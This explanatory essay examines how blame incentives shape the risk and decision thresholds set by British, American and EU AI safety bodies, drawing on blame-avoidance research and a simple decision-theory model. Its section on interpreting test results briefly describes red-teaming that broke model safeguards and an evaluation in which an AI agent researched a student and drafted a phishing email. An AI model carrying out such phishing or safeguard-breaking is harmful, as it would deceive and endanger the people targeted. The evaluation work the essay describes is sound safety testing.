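# How blame incentives shape the risk thresholds set by AI safety institutes

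## What do AI safety institutes decide, and what is a risk threshold?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, for abilities that could cause serious harm. Britain opened the first one in November 2023. The United States has a counterpart, and in the European Union an office of the European Commission does similar work with legal powers. Their staff must judge how capable a model has to be before it counts as dangerous, how to interpret unclear test results, and how much doubt to admit in public. They can err by passing a dangerous model or by flagging a harmless one as dangerous, and politicians, the press and the public may not punish the two mistakes equally.

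Officials may respond by choosing actions, rules or words to reduce the blame they may later receive, which political scientists call blame avoidance. Researchers have studied it in agencies that approve drugs, oversee nuclear plants, supervise banks and regulate utilities, but nobody seems to have measured it inside an AI safety institute. Any account of the institutes therefore has to combine evidence from older regulators, inference, and the institutes' own short record. It also has to start with who has the power to decide what, and the institutes have less power than their names suggest.

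### The three bodies and their tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described its job as testing advanced models before and after release, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public.

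The American body has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches a presidential order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, which Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes. The center has stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it signs voluntary agreements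 with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The same center is also industry's main point of contact in the government, and it represents American interests abroad by defending American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the rules for developers of general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. It has far more formal power than the other two bodies but few people to use it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency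 requirements* (2026).

Day to day, these bodies evaluate models. An evaluation is a structured attempt to find out what a model can do, and the AI Safety Institute (AISI) listed several methods. The cheapest is an automated question set. AISI's researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models, and accuracy rose from about 5 percent to 60 percent between 2021 and 2023. In red-teaming, experts spend time with a model and try to break its safeguards. In AISI's early work with the company Faculty AI, basic prompting broke them immediately, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. Human uplift studies test whether a person gets further in a harmful task with the model than with existing tools such as web search. In agent evaluations, the model is given tools and a goal and works through many steps by itself.

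All of these methods measure ability under test conditions, not harm, and most of the difficulty with thresholds comes from the gap between the two.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A threshold is a level at which somebody starts to treat a model differently. People in the field use the word for levels on quite different scales.

A compute threshold is a cutoff based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The best-known example is in the AI Act, which sets it at 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The threshold is easy to apply and hard to dispute because a developer can work out the figure without testing the model. But it is a crude proxy for capability, because two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ a good deal in what they can do.

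A capability threshold is a level of measured ability. If someone in 2021 had set one at 50 percent on AISI's microbiology questions, that year's models would have scored far below it and the best models of 2023 would have crossed it. A real example is the American category of "covered frontier model", which includes any model at or above a classified level of skill in cyber operations.

A risk threshold is a level of expected harm above which somebody judges a risk unacceptable. In the simplest version, expected harm is the probability of a bad event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose every tester agrees that a model could carry out an attack costing €1 billion. If the chance that someone uses it this way within a year is 1 in 100, the expected loss is €10 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is €100,000. Under a risk threshold of €1 million a year,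 the model would be unacceptable on the first estimate and acceptable on the second. No capability test could settle which estimate is right, because the probability depends on how many people would try, whether the safeguards hold, what the attackers could have done without the model, and how fast defenders patch their systems.

This is why most of the thresholds in use are based on capability or compute, as proxies for a risk threshold that nobody has written down. The executive order behind the American category has no figure for tolerable harm. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook, developers do estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can use a verbal score such as "moderate" instead of a number. The Code's example of a numerical format is "X-Y%" by "X-Y EUR damage", and the developer fills in the values.

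An official also has a decision threshold, which is the probability of danger at which they choose to warn or restrict. Someone who acts at a 5 percent chance of danger has a lower decision threshold than someone who waits for 50 percent, even if both have read the same test report and would agree on how much harm is tolerable. Official documents seldom mention this threshold, and an official may never state it, even privately.

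Officials can make two kinds of error wherever they set the threshold. A missed hazard, or false negative, is a dangerous model that they treat as acceptable. A false alarm, or false positive, is an acceptable model that they treat as dangerous. Suppose an agency gives models ten hacking tasks and classifies any model that solves at least six as dangerous. One model is a missed hazard because it solves only five in the short time testers allow, but could break into a hospital's network if given longer. Another is a false alarm because it solves seven only by having seen the answers to three of them in its training data, and it can do little outside the test. Raising the threshold to eight would clear the harmless model, but it would also clear more of the dangerous ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, while better tests can reduce both.

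False alarms also harm people, although the victims are harder to identify. A model that can find software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner. The American order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. An official who holds back such a model without good reason leaves those defenders with weaker tools.

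### Who draws the lines

Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) sets no binding threshold. It wrote in 2024 that it was "not a regulator" and offered a "secondary check". It said its evaluations were not comprehensive assessments and that the goal was "not to designate any system as 'safe'". It would give companies feedback without any warranty of accuracy, and they would remain responsible for their own release decisions. In July 2025 the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's Code still observed that AISI "does not even have regulation to enforce".

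AISI has a good scientific reason for refusing to certify models. A test can show that a model has an ability, but failure on a test does not prove that the ability is absent. The refusal is also convenient for AISI, because nobody can later cite a certificate against it if a model causes harm. The wording fits both motives equally well, so it does not prove either.

In the United States, an intelligence agency sets the threshold. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gives several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, makes the determination. The director must consult the National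 Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and, as appropriate, other officials from the Department of War. The order does not require the director to consult NIST. The departments consult NIST on section 3 as a whole, through the Secretary of Commerce, but the order never mentions CAISSI, the center inside NIST that tests models. CAISSI may supply evidence and methods, but it does not set this threshold.

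Crossing the threshold also has milder consequences for a developer than the word suggests. Under Section 3, the departments design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government. The 30 days come before that first limited release, not before the public launch. Under a further clause, the section cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

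The order does not define the category it covers. The US Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also reports that the administration required Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. That goes further than the voluntary framework provides for, and CAISI's own mandate gives it no such power.

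Europe has two kinds of threshold, one in law and one in each company's own documents. The legal threshold identifies models that pose systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced in DATUREX's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

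Crossing the compute threshold gives a model's developer extra duties but doesn't mean the model has been judged too dangerous to sell. The threshold is not purely technical. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany pressed for a higher figure to spare their own companies. The Commission can change the figure without reopening the law. The drafters of the Code had assumed that the duties would fall on only 5 to 15 developers, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

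Companies set the thresholds that come closer to a judgment of danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the relevant part of the Code of Practice. A developer that signs the Code promises to define "systemic risk tiers" for each risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, though they may also include risk estimates or a model's tendencies. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer then explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and why they are a sound basis for that judgment.

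The Code also requires a safety margin between what the developer measures and what it accepts. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after the test, for users getting around safeguards, and for under-elicitation, where testers fail to draw out everything the model can do. The Code requires only that the width of the margin be "appropriate". The developer makes the first judgment at every step. If it finds the risk acceptable, it may proceed. If not, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and repeat the whole assessment.

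In practice, the AI Office decides whether the risk threshold a developer has set, and its argument for that threshold, are good enough. The Office receives the developer's unredacted risk framework within five business days of its adoption. Before a model goes on the market, the Office also receives a report with a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including safety margins. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, so the Office can reject a signatory's reasoning.

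The Office has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. Under the Act, it may demand documents and information (Article 91), obtain access to a model and evaluate it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The fines go up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), and in serious cases the Office can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

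The Office has been careful to present these powers as a reserve. Its "first tool of choice" remains the technical compliance dialogue, a private exchange with the developer about its methods. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* adds that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". The Office's formal steps began with requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The limits of its authority are still in dispute. Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases to the public, and Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) reports that lawyers were contesting the law's reach in October.

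### Where blame can act

AI safety institutes mostly do not set binding risk thresholds. To see how fear of blame affects them, one therefore has to look at their smaller decisions as well as at whether it has raised or lowered a threshold. Blame could affect four kinds of choice, only one of which is how high to set a threshold.

Governments have to choose which capabilities to assess, and their choices differ. The American order covers only cyber capabilities. CAISI concentrates on what NIST calls "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The EU also includes loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. It would therefore scrutinize a model that was unremarkable at hacking but very good at manipulating its users, while the same model might never be reviewed under the American order. Agencies also choose which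 models to test, and they can't report dangers in the ones they leave out. AISI could not test every model in 2024, so it selected them by its estimate of how likely they were to have harmful capabilities, based on training compute and expected accessibility.

Another decision is how high to set the threshold. The NSA director sets one threshold, the Commission sets a compute figure, and companies write tiers and margins that the AI Office reviews. AISI and CAISI have little formal say in these decisions. Any influence they have comes from their advice and from the evidence that others use.

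Interpreting a test result leaves more room for judgment than outsiders tend to expect. In one early demonstration that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) described, the testing group METR told an AI agent to steal a student's login details by phishing, or sending a deceptive email. In one run the agent made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing message, but it failed to finish setting up an email account to send it from and never built the fake university website. From the same transcript, one official could record a failure because no attack took place, while another could record that the agent had done the hard parts and only clerical steps stood in the way. In its own summary, AISI wrote that current models were not yet fully autonomous because they regularly got stuck. This is fair, but it is also the reassuring way to describe the result.

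Finally, officials in all three systems have considerable discretion over what to publish. AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and it said it would publish "a select portion" of its results. The NSA's benchmark is secret by design. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that NIST's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency, and the Act's confidentiality rules cover what developers send to the AI Office under the Code. There are sound reasons for each of these restrictions, but they mean that outsiders often cannot tell whether an evaluator found nothing, found something ambiguous, or found something and did not disclose it. Some assessments are published, including CAISSI's report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, but the people writing them must still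 choose how much doubt to express.

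## Why do officials guard against blame more than they seek credit?

An official who decides what to test, or how much doubt to express in a report, knows that others will judge the decision later. In the 1980s the political scientist Kent Weaver argued that people punish officeholders for failures more than they reward them for successes. He was writing about elected politicians. The scientists and civil servants at an AI safety institute never face voters, so applying his argument to them requires further theory and evidence.

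### Weaver's argument

*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) starts from voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to react more strongly to a loss, or even the threat of one, than to a gain of the same size. Suppose a tax change costs a million people $100 a year each and gives another million the same amount. If 20 percent of the losers turn against the government because of it and only 10 percent of the winners turn toward it, the government loses a net 100,000 votes. Raising the winners' gain to $150 might not make up the difference, even though total gains would then exceed total losses.

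Politicians who want to keep their jobs therefore do better by preventing anger than by earning gratitude. They have other goals, such as carrying out their policies, but they must be in office to pursue them. *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance* (Hinterleitner and Sager, 2016) quotes Weaver's statement that those who fail to avoid blame "are likely to find themselves unemployed". The paper adds that the threat an officeholder perceives is what matters. A government with a large lead in the polls may pass an unpopular law without worrying much about blame.

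*News, Politics, and Negativity* describes an experiment in which researchers measured viewers' bodily reactions to real news reports. Negative news produced stronger and longer-lasting reactions than positive news. This supports the idea that bad news gets more attention, but it is only weak evidence about how people vote.

Weaver listed eight ways in which politicians act on the motive:

| Strategy | What the politician does | Example |
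|---|---|---|
| Limit the agenda | Keeps a costly choice from coming up | Swiss governments adapt national rules to EU law indirectly, to keep European integration out of public debate |
| Redefine the issue | Finds an option that spreads or removes the losses | A minister who would have to close one of two hospitals proposes a new one between the two towns |
| Throw good money after bad | Pays to postpone a loss | A government goes on subsidizing a shipyard that it expects to close anyway |
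| Pass the buck | Makes someone else take the decision | In 1990 the US Congress created an independent commission to recommend which military bases to close |
| Find a scapegoat | Says that someone else caused the harm | A new government attributes the budget deficit to the previous one |
| Jump on the bandwagon | Moves to the popular side | A legislator who privately opposes a tax cut votes for it once it is sure to pass |
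| Circle the wagons | Shares the decision so widely that nobody stands alone | The leaders of both US parties negotiate a budget deal in private and announce it together |
| "Stop me before I kill again" | Gives up the power to make a tempting choice | Congress tied Social Security pensions to inflation, so members no longer vote on regular increases |

Voting for higher pensions is popular, so in the pension example politicians gave up discretion that would have brought them credit. Weaver considered this willingness one of the more important effects of blame avoidance. He later described a similar device, "government by autopilot", in Brookings' *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*. Legislators agree on a trigger, for example a certain level of deficit, and once it is reached, an unpopular adjustment follows automatically unless they vote to stop it.

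A numerical threshold for AI models can also protect officials from blame. Exceeding the EU's compute threshold triggers extra duties, so nobody at the AI Office has to accuse a particular company. This protects the officials whether or not anyone chose the figure to avoid blame.

### Precautions before a failure and reactions after it

Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, applied the idea to public organizations generally in *The Blame Game* (2011). He sorted the ways of avoiding blame into three types, which Hinterleitner and Sager illustrate.

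Presentational strategies influence what people think happened. An official may justify the decision, keep a low profile until the story fades, or announce an inquiry to show commitment. Agency strategies, as Hood called them, change who is responsible, usually by delegating the decision or spreading it among many people. For example, officials who grant early parole to potentially dangerous prisoners often rely on a commission of experts to back them up. Policy strategies are rules and routines that leave little for which an individual can be blamed, such as a formula that adjusts a payment for inflation, or a strict reading of a controversial rule where the law would allow a lenient one.

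Someone who evaluates AI models can guard against blame by calling an awkward result preliminary, leaving the release decision to the developer, or running only the tests that a published protocol prescribes. Each of these can also be good scientific practice, so the motive is hard to identify from outside.

Hinterleitner and Sager argue that researchers have mixed up two kinds of behavior that work differently, taking precautions before anything has gone wrong and defending oneself afterward. They borrow Machiavelli's fox, who recognizes traps, for the first and his lion, who frightens off wolves, for the second. In their model, an event has some probability of becoming a public scandal, and a scandal has some probability of damaging the officeholder, for instance through demotion or a lost reputation. If the first probability is 20 percent and the second is 50 percent, the official faces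 a 10 percent chance of damage. Precautions can reduce both probabilities. A quiet procedure makes a scandal less likely, and delegating responsibility in advance gives the official someone else to blame if one occurs. After the scandal has broken, the official can reduce only the second probability, and mostly with words, because handing responsibility to someone else right after a disaster is not credible.

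Precautions also have a drawback, because an official who has made a decision less visible, or handed it to a commission, can't easily take credit when it turns out well. Officials also can't delegate every task. Hinterleitner and Sager therefore expect them to concentrate their precautions on the matters that look most dangerous to them, and to use more of them in fields that are prone to crises. An official who is already under attack doesn't face this trade-off and will use every defence available.

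They also follow Hood in treating blame as two perceptions, that harm has occurred and that a particular person or body is responsible for it. Complicated arrangements protect the people inside them by making responsibility harder to assign. If a covered frontier model helped someone shut down an American water utility, the public would have to work out how far the NSA director, the center at NIST and the developer were each responsible. Such an arrangement doesn't prove that anyone wanted to avoid blame, because officials can be protected by a structure that others built for different reasons.

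Precautions against blame are especially hard to study because a successful one leaves no scandal to examine. Hinterleitner and Sager suggest comparing policy fields with different risks of blame, or working backward from an arrangement to the decisions that created it. The internal records of AI safety institutes are mostly closed, so comparing the institutes with other regulators is the more practical method.

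### Reputation as a different motive

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, explains agencies' behavior by their reputations, meaning what their various audiences believe about them. He set out the theory most fully in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the US Food and Drug Administration. A good reputation brings an agency public support and some freedom from political interference, so its staff have reason to build one as well as defend it.

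Carpenter and George Krause distinguish four dimensions of reputation. The performative dimension is whether the agency gets results, which for an AI safety institute would include finding dangerous abilities before criminals do. The moral dimension is whether it is honest and protects the people it is supposed to protect. The procedural dimension is whether it follows the law and its own rules, and the technical dimension is whether its staff have the knowledge and skill for the work. An institute could do well on one dimension and badly on another, for example if it has excellent scientists but publishes their findings months after the model is in wide use.

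Different audiences care about different dimensions of an agency's reputation. In *Understanding reputational concerns within government agencies*, Kolltveit, Karlsen and Askim mention politicians, the media and demanding users of public services. An AI safety institute also has to think about outside researchers, and about developers, on whom it may depend for access to unreleased models. Publishing the full details of a test would let researchers check the institute's work and would probably raise their opinion of it, but might lower a developer's, because the details could help people break the model's safeguards.

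An agency that is protecting its reputation may accept some accusations to avoid others, whereas a simple theory of blame avoidance predicts that officials will try to deflect any serious accusation. An institute known for careful science could put up with complaints about delay rather than publish a result that might not survive scrutiny. An institute that had made its name by warning the government quickly might accept that some of its warnings will turn out to be wrong. Researchers have also used reputation to explain when a regulator answers its critics and when it stays silent.

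Accepting blame may also be good politics. Miller and Reeves (2021) ran survey experiments in which an elected executive either took responsibility for the handling of a crisis or shifted it to others. Taking responsibility preserved more public support, partly because it made the executive look like a stronger leader. The experiments tested responses after a failure, so executives may still prefer to avoid the failure altogether. They also involved elected leaders, and a little-known agency may get less credit for candor.

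Agencies may find it hard to make up for a weakness in one aspect of their reputation with strength in another when the audience is the general public. *A Multidimensional Reputation Barometer for Public Agencies*, which developed a questionnaire for measuring reputation, found that performance, procedure and morality all mattered, but that only people who had dealt with an agency directly could judge them separately. An AI developer that has worked with an institute may therefore consider it slow but competent. Most voters have never dealt with one, so a single well-publicized mistake could lower their opinion of everything the institute does.

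### How people assign blame

Voters can't dismiss appointed officials, but politicians can cut their budgets, change their duties or replace their leaders. Weaver's argument therefore applies to these officials only if politicians judge them with the same bias that voters show.

*Politicians happy to blame public servants* (Donaldson, 2018) describes Poul Nielsen and Donald Moynihan's experiments on Danish politicians. The researchers showed politicians data on school performance and asked how responsible education managers were for it. Seeing the data made politicians more willing to hold managers responsible only when performance was poor, and managers got no matching credit when it was good. Nielsen and Moynihan concluded that officials who understand this have an incentive to avoid low scores rather than to achieve high ones.

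The reaction also depended on politics. When the experimenters added that the teachers' unions considered the data untrustworthy, left-wing politicians became less likely to blame the managers, while conservatives did not change their minds. Officials can therefore expect some protection if a group trusted by the politicians they answer to disputes the evidence. School results are routine annual statistics, whereas an AI safety institute may have no comparable score, and its worst failure could be a single event. The Danish result therefore supports the direction of the bias but does not show how large it would be for AI.

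People also judge a decision by how it turned out, even when luck decided the outcome. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), which reports five studies with undergraduates. In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from it. Students rated the decision as better when they read that the man had survived than when they read that he had died, although the physician had known the same things in both versions. Outcomes affected the students' judgments even though they said, when asked, that outcomes should not count.

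An evaluator who clears a model after estimating a 2 percent chance that it is dangerous is in a position similar to the physician's. If the estimate is right, 49 of every 50 such decisions will end well. In the remaining case, many people will conclude that the evaluator reasoned badly. Keeping a record of what was known at the time should help, but Baron and Hershey's students had that information and still showed the bias.

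*Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (James, Jilke and colleagues, 2015) tested whether delegation protects officeholders from this kind of judgment, using an online experiment about badly maintained streets in England. James and colleagues randomly assigned 1,000 citizens to one of four groups. One group read nothing about who managed the work. The others read that politicians were involved in managing it, that a unit inside the local government managed it, or that a private firm managed it under contract.

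People blamed politicians more when they read that politicians were involved than when they had no information about who was. They blamed politicians less when a unit inside government was in charge than when politicians were. Contracting the work to a private firm made no difference to blame compared with either political management or no information. These results suggest that a politician who wants protection from blame would do better to delegate the work to public managers than to a company.

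A larger replication by Walker, James and colleagues (2024) complicates that advice. It repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in a Western setting, Hong Kong and South Korea, and found that contracting out to a private firm did help politicians avoid blame. It is not clear why the results differ. *Private Contracting and Citizen Attitudes Toward Local Government*, which reports another survey experiment, found that contracting makes people less likely to connect a service with the government, but also that they blame local government for a contractor's failures more readily than they praise it for a contractor's successes.

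Delegation can reduce the blame politicians face, but they can't rely on any one form of it. Britain's AISI is a unit inside a government department, like the unit that reduced blame in the English experiment. That experiment doesn't show whether the public would blame AISI instead of ministers for a missed hazard, because James and colleagues measured how much people blamed politicians, not how much of that blame moved to the managers. The harm in the experiment, a badly repaired street, was also small and familiar. Ministers might have to answer for a large cyberattack no matter who had tested the model.

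### How often officials decide defensively

The experiments above show that blame is uneven, but not that officials change their decisions because of it. Defensive regulation occurs when an official responds to this uneven blame by choosing the option that is easiest to defend afterwards over the one they believe is best for the public.

An official regulates defensively when they think a model is harmless but restrict it because nobody gets into trouble for restricting a model. An official who restricts a model out of a sincere belief that it is dangerous is not regulating defensively, even if the belief is wrong. Defensive regulation can also mean doing nothing. Battini and Decarolis's *Defensive Administration* includes officials who remain inactive, or avoid a decision that would serve the public, because they fear a personal loss.

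The best available figures on how common this is come from Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A* (short for "cover your ass"). They surveyed 950 managers across six levels of a large German public administration. They told the managers that a defensive decision is one that puts self-protection ahead of the best option for the organization, then asked each manager how many of their own 10 most important decisions in the past 12 months had had a "defensive component".

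The average answer was 2.5. About 80 percent of the managers reported at least one defensive decision, and 17 percent said at least half of their decisions were defensive. Defensive decisions appeared at every level of the hierarchy. For comparison, Artinger and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 93 percent of American doctors reported some defensive practice, such as ordering scans that patients did not need.

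Artinger and colleagues consider their figure conservative, since people tend to underreport such behavior. Superiors also passed the invitation down by email, and those who feared embarrassing answers may not have forwarded it. Both points are reasonable, but the figure may also be too high. Managers read at the start of the question that such decisions were frequent, which may have encouraged them to report some. A decision with a defensive "component" might also have been right on other grounds.

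The managers' own examples show that much of this behavior has little to do with public blame. In 35 percent of the examples, managers were avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and in 19 percent they were giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager kept a senior colleague on the team to avoid a confrontation, even though he or she expected severe consequences for the service, parts of which then stalled for 16 months. Politics came up in only 9 percent of the examples. About a third of the managers said the elected local government directly influenced their work, and this group reported no more defensive decisions than the others after the researchers controlled for other differences.

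How a team treated failure mattered more. Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their team responded to errors by looking for the cause rather than the person responsible. The correlation was −0.31, so this attitude could account for roughly a tenth of the variation among managers. Managers also reported somewhat fewer defensive decisions when staff felt free to raise problems with their superiors. A survey at one point in time can't establish causation, because managers who decide defensively may also create teams that hide mistakes.

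*Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 315 managers in a large organization responded to invented scenarios. Defensive decisions increased when people could not safely admit mistakes and their leader also did not behave authentically. An authentic leader made up for the lack of safety, but made no further difference where people already felt safe. The experiment is better evidence of a cause, although the managers' choices had no real consequences for them.

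If AI safety institutes resemble these organizations, an evaluator's immediate superior may have more influence than newspapers or parliament. A director who asked "who signed this off?" after every disputed finding would give staff a reason to protect themselves, even if the public never heard of the disputes. The comparison is limited because the German managers mostly dealt with ordinary matters such as personnel and services, while an institute's most important decisions could affect national security.

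### Professional duty

Many officials would say that this argument misses why they do the job. A scientist who joins a government institute may have turned down a much larger salary at an AI company, and probably did not do so to avoid trouble. The German survey is consistent with this view, since the managers reported that three quarters of their most important decisions had no defensive component.

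One reply is that dutiful people make defensive decisions too. *The effects of public service motivation, risk propensity and risk perception* (2022) reports a survey of 144 public financial managers in Germany that found no significant direct relationship between defensive decisions and public service motivation, the wish to serve the public through one's work. If a sense of duty strongly protected against defensive decisions, the more motivated managers should have reported clearly fewer of them. But a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect, and motivation might still affect decisions indirectly, for instance by changing how risky they seem.

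Another reply, based on Weaver's point about survival, is that officials who want to do good need to keep their positions, and their agency needs to keep its budget and powers. This is less persuasive for a civil servant with a secure job than for a politician before an election, but it is more persuasive for an institute as a whole. The American center, for example, depends on an administration that also expects it to defend American technology against foreign regulation. Its staff could sincerely decide to soften one report so that they would still be there to write the next, and they would probably see this as their duty even though it is blame avoidance under Weaver's theory.

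Carpenter's theory makes the two motives even harder to separate. Scientists want a good reputation among their peers, which they earn largely by doing careful work, so concern for that reputation may lead evaluators to improve their tests. Following professional standards also gives evaluators a good answer to critics if a model later causes harm.

Duty and the wish to avoid blame favor different choices when an official's own judgment differs from the option that is easiest to defend. Suppose a model passes every test in the agreed protocol, but an experienced evaluator has seen it behave in ways that suggest it could do much more with better tools. An evaluator acting from duty would report the suspicion and ask for more time. But if the suspicion proves wrong, the evaluator will have delayed a product on a hunch, whereas if it proves right and nobody reported it, most of the blame will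 fall on the protocol. If the report says only that the model passed, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluator had no doubts or kept them private.

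## How does blame move a decision threshold, and in which direction?

An evaluator who suspects that a model is more dangerous than its test results indicate has to decide how strong that suspicion must be before acting on it. Decision theory can be used to calculate this threshold for an evaluator who cares only about the public. Including blame in the calculation changes the threshold, and can make the evaluator more or less cautious.

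### The rule without blame

Suppose an official must either restrict a model or allow it, and believes there is a probability p that it is dangerous. A missed hazard would cost the public M, a false alarm would cost F, and correct decisions cost nothing. Allowing the model has an expected cost of p × M. Restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. The official should restrict when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, and the two are equal when

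p = F / (F + M)

This is the decision threshold. If M is 9 and F is 1, the threshold is 10 percent, so the official should restrict a model with a 15 percent chance of being dangerous and allow one with a 5 percent chance. The units of M and F don't matter because the threshold depends only on their ratio.

Doctors face a similar choice about whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds, and between them the best choice is another test. An AI evaluator can also call a result inconclusive, but the choice between restricting and allowing is enough to show the effect of blame.

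The formula can also be used to infer the values behind a threshold. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives an illustration in which doctors who follow up a mammogram when the chance of cancer exceeds 5 percent catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. At 2 percent, they catch 95 cancers but alarm 50 healthy women. A doctor who chooses 5 percent is treating a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and one who chooses 2 percent is treating it as 49 times as bad. Herzog (2016) observes in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* that decision makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to reveal this ratio, or don't know that they have one.

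### Adding blame

An official who thinks only about blame counts only the harm that comes back to the agency. How much comes back depends on traceability, which is how likely people are to notice a harm and tie it to a particular agency decision. Suppose that when they do, they blame the agency in proportion to the harm. Let m be the share of the cost of missed hazards that returns as blame, and f the share for false alarms. The agency then faces costs of mM and fF, and its threshold is

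p = fF / (fF + mM)

If the public costs are still 9 and 1, but an agency gets the full blame for its missed hazards (m = 1) and only a quarter of the blame for its false alarms (f = 0.25), its threshold is 0.25/9.25, or about 0.03. It would restrict a model with a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, although the public would be better off if it allowed the model. False alarms could draw this little blame if the developer of a restricted model bears a quarter of the cost and complains, while the rest falls on hospitals and small utilities that never learn how the model would have helped them.

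Now suppose that investigators can seldom work out which AI model an attacker used, so the agency is blamed for only a tenth of the harm from missed hazards (m = 0.1). Developers bear the whole cost of false alarms and publicize it, so the agency is blamed for all of it (f = 1). The threshold rises to 1/1.9, or about 0.53. The agency would then allow a model with a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, although the public would want it restricted. An agency with a threshold above one half acts as though a false alarm were worse than a missed hazard, although in this example a missed hazard is nine times worse.

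Blame can therefore raise or lower the threshold. In this formula, the total amount of blame doesn't matter. The threshold would still be 0.10 if half the cost of each mistake returned as blame, or only a hundredth. An agency with fierce critics on both sides could make better decisions than one with a single persistent critic.

Few officials think only about blame, and a sense of duty reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. For an official who weighs the public's losses and the agency's blame equally, the thresholds in the two examples would be about 0.06 and 0.17.

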